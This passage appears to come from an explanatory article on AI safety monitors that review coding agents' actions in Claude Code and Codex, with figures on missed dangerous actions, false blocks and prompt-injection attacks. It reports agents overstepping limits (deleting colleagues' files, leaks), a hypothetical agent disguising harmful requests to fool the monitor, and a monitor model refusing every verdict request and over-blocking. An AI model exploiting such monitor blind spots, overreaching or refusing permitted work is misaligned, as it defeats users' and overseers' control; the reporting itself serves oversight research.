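Professional testers could presumably recognise most of these commands if asked to look carefully. They don't become less intelligent over fifty requests, so the most likely explanation is that they stop reading. Testers who got through that many requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The monitor's advantage here was attention, and a less capable reviewer that reads every command can easily outperform a more capable one that skips some.

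Ordinary use shows a similar pattern. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Part of the difference is that most individual commands are harmless, but a plan also gives people more to evaluate.

The testers would have added almost nothing as a second line of defence. They stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed, which would have raised the total stopped from 89% to 89.6% (943 of 1,053). An operator that wants people to handle escalated cases well should probably escalate few enough that people still read them.

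The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so they may have been more careless than real users. The comparison also includes only dangerous commands, so it measures miss rates but not false block rates. And because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study barely tests the monitor's known weakness, which is deciding what a user has agreed to.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

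### Facts the monitor gets, and facts it doesn't

A monitor can't use a fact that is missing from its input, however carefully it reads. In adversarial tests, the monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic hardened it, mainly by giving it more context, such as lookups of repository visibility and Git status.

The monitor doesn't always block an action when a fact is missing. If nothing shows whether a repository is public, it treats the repository as private and doesn't block a push on that ground alone. It can therefore approve a leak because a lookup failed. Treating the repository as public would be safer, but programmers push code all day, and blocking every uncertain push would make the agent tiresome to use.

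Anthropic deliberately withholds other information to protect the monitor from persuasion by the agent and from prompt injection. In the March design, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the monitor did worse on overreaching actions. When it withheld the user's messages as well as the explanations and results, the monitor missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

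A monitor that isn't given the results of the agent's searches can't always check even a small request. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster and proposes to cancel job abc123. The monitor receives the job's number but not the search results that would show whose job it is, so it can't determine whether the agent found the right job, picked a colleague's with a similar name, or made the number up.

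### Auto-review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI relies more on restricting what the agent can do. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot access the network. Its monitor judges only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result of this approach with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

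| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the monitor | 720 |
| – the monitor approved | 713 |
| – the monitor denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – the monitor denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Without the monitor, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. But the sandbox, which needs no intelligence, made 93% of the actions safe enough to skip review. The sandbox plays the same role as the range of conditions in which an aircraft's backup controller can recover.

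Trębacz and colleagues tested safety on invented cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The monitor denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions, which included unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Its 9.7% miss rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from real incidents. The monitor also denied 99.3% of actions in which hidden instructions had led the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. The figure was 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, although the researchers often agreed that the actions the monitor let through weren't serious.

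False blocks are harder to count. The monitor approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved and denied the other 0.9%. Some of those denials were probably correct if Codex's users click through requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did. An operator that treats users' approvals as the correct answers will count it as an error when the monitor blocks an action that users should have denied.

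OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this monitor receives the results of commands but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve one retry of that exact action, but the monitor reviews the retry and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that type of block.

Trębacz and colleagues don't claim that the monitor protects against an agent that is secretly working against its user. Such an agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the monitor doesn't check. People and AI systems brought in to attack the monitor also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

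A monitor's effect also depends on the agent. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, attacked both products with instructions hidden in web pages and other content. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with neither sandbox nor monitor and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time without a monitor and never in auto mode. Auto-review apparently stopped far more attacks because its agent was more vulnerable to them. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since changed its monitor.

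### Which models do the checking

Both companies have replaced their monitors since launch. The table also draws on an independent test in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the monitor and agent models tested in each product.

| Product and date | Monitor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 |
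| Claude Code, November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 by default | User's choice; Sonnet 5.5 in the independent test |
| Codex, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason briefly | Not stated |
| Codex, November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | User's choice; GPT-5.5 in the independent test |

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on all Claude Code plans. In many sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the agent's own requests, so Claude Code doesn't need to call a separate monitor. If the server is reviewing a session but returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action.

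Vaughan's *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved Auto-review from GPT-5.4 to Luna at the end of July. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents Luna as its fastest and most affordable model, below Terra and Sol. Luna costs one twenty-fifth as much as Sol to read the same text, so a programmer using Sol as the agent has a much cheaper model checking it.

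Luna is newer than GPT-5.4 as well as cheaper, and OpenAI says it performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier. The new monitor could therefore be better than the old one even if it is further behind the agent. That would be consistent with Trębacz and colleagues' finding that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at working out what users intended.

### When nobody has stated the limits

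Yang and colleagues tested whether a stronger monitor would make fewer mistakes. They ran the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete leftover files from a range of experiments. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the user doesn't say so. The agent proposes to delete someone else's files, and the monitor approves.

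Claude Code's monitor missed 54% of the actions that the answer key ruled out, Qwen Code's missed 80%, and Codex's missed 93%. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each monitor judged only the actions its own agent proposed, and Claude Code's agent proposed just 24 that the key ruled out.

Yang and colleagues then sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 82 of 84, compared with 77 for Luna. The stronger Qwen model missed 26 of 35, compared with 25 for the weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of 24, compared with ten for Sonnet 5, but that was because it refused all 197 requests for a reasoned verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 with Sonnet 5 to 134 with Opus 5.5.

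Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable monitor would have lacked this information too, so these results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding about stronger models. The test's designers left the limits out on purpose, and one could argue that many of the "misses" were reasonable readings of what the user said. A cautious monitor could still have asked whose files the user meant.

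Next, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request to state its limits. For example, the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, are part of a particular project and are in the development area. The monitors then judged the same actions again.

| Monitor | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, limits unstated | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
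| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is higher than before because its monitor judged the same 24 actions differently when run again. Both error rates fell, which wouldn't happen if the monitor had only become stricter. But the sentences came from the answer key, so they included every limit, and a real user would forget some.

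Yang and colleagues also gave nine models the same instructions and varied what they could see. Without stated limits, showing the models the results of the agent's earlier commands didn't help, and the overall miss rate went from 58% to 62%. Stating the limits alone reduced it to 9%, and showing the results as well reduced it to 2%. If Maria's jobs are off limits, for example, the monitor needs to know both that rule and which jobs are hers. With the limits stated, showing the earlier results reduced the miss rate for cancelled jobs from 60% to 4%. Claude Code's monitor normally can't see those results.

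Some of Codex's remaining mistakes had a different cause. Its monitor rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with stated limits, it correctly gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. Claude Code's monitor tends instead to identify the danger but wrongly infer that the user consented. For Codex, a fixed rule that blocks every action with a low authorisation rating would have stopped all 16 without a more intelligent monitor.

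The stated limits helped the agents even more. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks from the start with the extra sentences, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts.
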